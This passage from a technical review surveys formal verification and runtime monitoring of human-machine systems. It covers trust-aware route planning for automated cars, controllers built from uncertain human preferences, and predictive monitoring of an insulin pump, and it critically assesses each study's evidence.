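Directed game refinement also differs from counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, an automatic procedure that Wimmer and colleagues mention as a use for counterexamples. In that procedure, an algorithm checks a simplified model, tests whether any counterexample also exists in the detailed model, and adds detail if it does not. This can be automated because the detailed model already contains the missing information. Directed game refinement needs new facts about people, which no algorithm can derive from the game. Neither procedure repairs the plan by itself, although solving the refined game produces a new strategy for the drone.

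An engineer who repeats the process until performance is satisfactory has a reason to keep narrowing the region, because each cut makes the promised time look better whether or not the data support the cut. It would be safer to decide in advance how much evidence is needed to exclude a behaviour, and to accept the resulting performance.

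## What to do when the human model is uncertain or wrong

Recording what operators do can show, for example, how often they pick a risky road, but a guarantee may depend on things that are harder to record. A driver may take the wheel because of distrust of the car or another state of mind that no sensor measures directly. Engineers may know only roughly what a person prefers or how likely each action is. People may also do something the model doesn't include. Feng and various co-authors have tried a different remedy for each problem, and to address the last one they have moved from calculations at design time to checks at runtime.

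### Trust that the car can't observe

*Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (Sheng, Pakdamanian et al., 2022) plans routes for a car that drives itself while its driver stays ready to take over. Feng wrote the paper with Shili Sheng, Erfan Pakdamanian, David Parker and three researchers from Toyota. The car has to cross a small map where each stretch of road has at most one incident: a pedestrian crossing the road, an obstacle in the lane or an oncoming truck in the next lane. The model is a POMDP in which the only hidden part of the state is the driver's trust, on a scale from 1 to 7. The car can observe the rest, which is its position, the incident ahead and whether it can handle that incident.

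Trust changes at each incident according to

next trust = α × trust + β + random noise

where α and β depend on the kind of incident, on whether the driver takes over and on how the car copes. Trust in turn affects the driver's decision. Let S(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), a function that turns any number into a probability. The driver's belief that the car will cope is b = S(κ × trust + λ), and the probability that the driver leaves the car in control is

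S( b × r₁ + (1 − b) × r₂ )

Here r₁ is the reward if the car handles the incident and r₂ the reward if it fails:

| | Pedestrian | Obstacle | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car succeeds | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Car fails | −9 | −6 | 0 |
| Driver takes over | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The planner uses the same rewards, plus 5 for an empty stretch of road, to choose the route.

To estimate the other numbers, Sheng and colleagues showed 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk videos of nine simulated incidents each, filmed from the driver's seat. Participants said whether they would take over, watched what followed and rated their trust again. A model that includes trust fitted their decisions better than one without it, with log-likelihoods of −359 and −447 respectively. If those figures cover all 900 decisions, the model with trust gave the choices people made a typical probability of 0.67, compared with 0.61 for the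 model without it. The gain is modest, and it was measured on the same data used to set the parameters.

The university's ethics rules did not allow the videos to show crashes or near-crashes, so the model was built without evidence of how trust changes after the car fails.

The trust-aware planner chose a route where the driver meets the truck, then an empty road, the obstacle and finally the pedestrian. The planner that ignores trust chose a route with the same four situations in a different order, starting with the pedestrian and ending with the truck. Sheng and colleagues then tested the routes with 22 people in a driving simulator on a moving platform, 11 on each route. Drivers on the trust-based route took over less often, earned higher total rewards (a difference significant at the 1% level) and generally reported more trust. They also tended to find their route easier to drive.

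Both routes had the same incidents, and the simulated car could handle all of them, so any driver who never intervened scored 11 points. Each takeover reduced the score by 3 points at the pedestrian, 2 at the obstacle and 1 at the truck. The higher rewards therefore show only that drivers intervened less in a car that did not need them to. In a car that sometimes fails, the same route might make drivers too relaxed to step in at the pedestrian. Sheng and colleagues warn that too much trust can lead to fatal crashes, but their experiment did not test for it.

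The results also show a fault in the takeover formula. For the truck, r₁ is 1 and r₂ is 0, so the probability of leaving the car in control can't exceed S(1), or 73%, however much the driver trusts it, and the model must predict a takeover at least 27% of the time. None of the 22 drivers took over at the truck. If the true rate were 27%, that would happen in about one in a thousand such experiments. More data would not fix this, because the formula itself sets the limit.

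Sheng and colleagues also used PRISM to weigh trust against other goals. The shortest route from A to K runs through C, E and I, while the one that leaves the driver with the most trust on arrival runs through D, F and H and is longer. (The model is public, on PRISM's *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* page.)

They list several obstacles to using the method on real roads. Their trust model is an average over 100 people, so a real car would need a cheap way to measure each driver's trust as it changes, without invading the driver's privacy. It would also have to solve much larger POMDPs in real time. Every new kind of incident needs another study to collect data, and every new map needs another experiment to test the routes. They expect those experiments to be the bottleneck on larger maps.

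### Rough preferences and missing probabilities

In the drone study, the operator could pick a point on the trade-off curve between time and risk. But people may not know exactly how they would trade one for the other, and different ways of asking them give different answers. In *Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis with Uncertain Human Preferences* (2021), Chen, Boggess, Parker and Feng therefore describe a preference as a range of weights for each objective.

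In one example, a rescue robot must reach a victim by a short route while passing through few fire zones. One route has an expected distance of 6.66 and an expected risk of 1.12. Another has a distance of 8.89 and no risk. The person gives distance a weight between 0.2 and 0.7, and risk a weight between 0.5 and 0.9. Since the weights must add up to 1, the weight on distance must be between 0.2 and 0.5. The short route is better if that weight is above about one third, and the safe route is better if it is below, so the person's ranges don't determine which route the robot should take.

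The algorithm returns a multi-strategy, which may allow several actions in the same state, and it allows as many as it can while staying sound. Soundness means that, whichever allowed actions the robot takes, its expected distance stays between 6.66 and 8.89 and its expected risk between 0 and 1.12, the ranges that the person's possible preferences would produce. This does not guarantee the best route for the person's true preference. A route as long as the safe one and as risky as the short one would also meet the definition, though in this example the multi-strategy allows only the two good routes.

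In an online study with 100 people, participants preferred a plan based on their own stated preferences to an arbitrary plan 63% of the time. This is better than chance, but they still chose the arbitrary plan more than a third of the time.

A group that includes Topcu, Feng's co-author on the drone study, handles unknown probabilities with something like the admissible operating region, but only where the data are insufficient. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Complex Cognitive Tasks* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2016) starts from a learned model of how people walk along a pavement while they avoid obstacles, pick up litter and follow a path. The model scores each possible step by the nearest obstacle, the nearest litter and the nearest point on the path, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. On a grid, two obstacles are often equally near, and the model then gives two probabilities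 for the same step. In the paper's worked example, with the formula's randomness parameter set to 0.1, the chance that the walker goes straight on is 77% or 98%, depending on which obstacle is used.

*Model Checking For Safe Navigation Among Humans* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2018) leaves such cases open "instead of guessing", and proposes doing the same where there are too few observations. The result is a stochastic game in which the second player chooses between the two distributions but has no choice where the data are clear. This is much less pessimistic than letting the human do anything, but it takes a lot of computation. For a grid of only 8 by 8 cells, the 2016 version of the game had 16 million states and took over twenty hours to build.

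### Behaviour that the model leaves out

The walker in these games turns left, turns right or goes straight on, and never stands still. A worst-case analysis of these moves therefore does not cover a person who stops to answer the phone.

Shuyang Dong, Meiyi Ma, Josephine Lamp, Sebastian Elbaum, Matthew Dwyer and Feng address this problem in *Quantitative Predictive Monitoring and Control for Safe Human-Machine Interaction* (2025) by monitoring the system while it runs. They train a neural network to predict how the system will behave next from its recent behavior, rather than specifying what a person may do. Their main example is an insulin pump for Type 1 diabetes, which has to keep the patient's blood glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL even though meals and metabolism vary. The network predicts glucose over the next half hour.

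The network makes each forecast 30 times, each time leaving out a different random selection of its connections. The spread of the results gives a 95% confidence band of values for each future moment. A monitor compares the band with the requirement and computes two margins, one for the worst case in the band and one for the best.

Suppose glucose must always stay above 70. At one moment the band runs from 60 to 80, so the margins are 60 − 70 = −10 and 80 − 70 = +10, and the patient may or may not be in danger. Later the band runs from 40 to 65, with margins of −30 and −5. Because the requirement must hold throughout, the monitor keeps the lowest worst-case margin and the lowest best-case margin, which gives −30 to −5. Even in the best case, glucose falls 5 below the limit at some point. If glucose only had to rise above 70 at one of these moments, the monitor would keep the highest margins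 instead, giving −10 to +10.

The controller acts on the worst case. At −30 it stops the steady background supply of insulin. Between −20 and 0 it would cut the supply by a fifth. If the forecast is too high, it raises the supply by 20% or 50%. It can also give the insulin for a meal up to about 45 minutes early, unless glucose is already low or may soon be.

Dong and colleagues prove that the monitor is sound. If the worst-case margin is positive, every glucose trajectory within the predicted band meets the requirement, and if the best-case margin is zero or negative, none does. The proof doesn't apply when the patient's actual glucose leaves the band, as it may. Even if the band contained the true value 95% of the time at each step, and misses were independent, it would contain all ten values in a half-hour forecast only about 60% of the time.

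This is monitoring rather than model checking, because the monitor checks only one forecast, made from the present state, and not the other behaviours the system could show. An engineer can't use it to calculate in advance how likely a failure is, which was possible for the warehouse robot's ten meetings.

Dong and colleagues tested the controller for seven simulated days on 30 virtual patients, in a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved for preclinical experiments. They compared it with the simulator's standard controller:

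| Virtual patients | Time in range, standard controller | Time in range, new controller | Change in number of hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 adults | 90.9% | 96.3% | significant fall (p = 0.01) |
| 10 adolescents | 80.9% | 85.2% | fall not significant (p = 0.09) |
| 10 children | 63.6% | 74.8% | fall not significant (p = 0.33) |

A hazard here is an episode of low or high glucose. Time in range rose significantly in all three groups, but children's glucose was still too low 19.3% of the time, or more than four and a half hours a day.

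Some of the improvement may come from earlier dosing rather than from the forecasts. The new controller receives the time of the next planned meal and can give insulin before it, while the standard controller waits for the meal. Earlier studies had already found early dosing helpful, and Dong and colleagues report no test of it alone. Early dosing also reintroduces the assumption that the patient will eat as planned, and a patient who gets the insulin and then skips the meal risks low glucose.

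In an appendix, Dong and colleagues apply the method to a simulated car that follows another on a straight road. The requirement is that its acceleration and braking both stay below 6 m/s². The average number of violations fell from 4.9 to 0.5 with a cautious driver and from 4.2 to 0.5 with an aggressive one, at slightly lower speeds. Both drivers are programs in the simulator. The new controller also caps the throttle and brake regardless of the forecast, and this cap could remove many of the violations by itself. The requirement also doesn't cover collisions, so a driver who brakes very hard to avoid one would violate it.

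Another way to set the width of the band is to use the forecasts' past errors. Sheng, Yu and colleagues, including Feng, do this for a robot among pedestrians in *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024). They draw a circle around each predicted position, with a radius that depends on how far off recent predictions were, and block any move that could bring the robot too close. They prove that, averaged over the long run, the robot keeps its distance with probability at least 1 − δ, where the engineer chooses δ. The proof assumes that the robot sees every pedestrian's position exactly, estimates its own position almost perfectly and always has a safe move available. Because the guarantee is a long-run average, it does not limit the risk at any one moment, such as when a crowd suddenly forms.

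With δ at 0.05, the robot kept its distance between 95.1% and 98.8% of the time in simulated grids, compared with 87.2% to 94.4% when nothing blocked its moves. The pedestrians followed paths recorded from real people, so they could not react to the robot.

### How much of the system can anyone verify?

*Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, calls it "unrealistic to verify a complete human-robot system" because physical systems are uncertain, people differ, and the two affect each other. It still recommends formal models, because writing one forces engineers to state their assumptions about the person. They can then see where the guarantee stops applying and design the system to degrade gracefully when an assumption fails. The article also recommends combining model checking with monitoring and testing, since none of them is enough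 on its own.

One of its arguments is that people become less careful with a machine as they get used to it, cutting corners and leaving less room around obstacles. A model based on past behaviour may therefore fit new operators but later become wrong because the machine works well. The trust POMDP can represent part of this change, since it models trust as rising with good experiences. But each driver spent about 40 minutes on the whole simulator experiment, and people may go on adapting for months.

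Feng's present position is close to the article's. In the current research statement, Feng writes that "offline guarantees are insufficient" for AI systems that act in changing physical and human environments, and that engineers must assure their safety continuously. Feng's programme still includes assurance at design time.

In the driving case, the monitor's warnings came 1.5 to 1.7 seconds before a violation on average, compared with about 19 to 23 minutes in the glucose case. A warning helps only if the machine still has a safe action left, so an engineer must check whether it will before anyone uses the system.

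Feng is also working on learning under safety constraints and on collaboration between people and AI. In the collaboration work, Feng wants controllers to use explanations and the person's trust as signals while they run, which would extend the use of trust beyond route planning. In December 2025, Feng received a grant on trustworthy AI from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder of research, according to Feng's news page at the University of Virginia. Dong and colleagues list real-world tests and human-robot interaction as future work for the runtime monitor.
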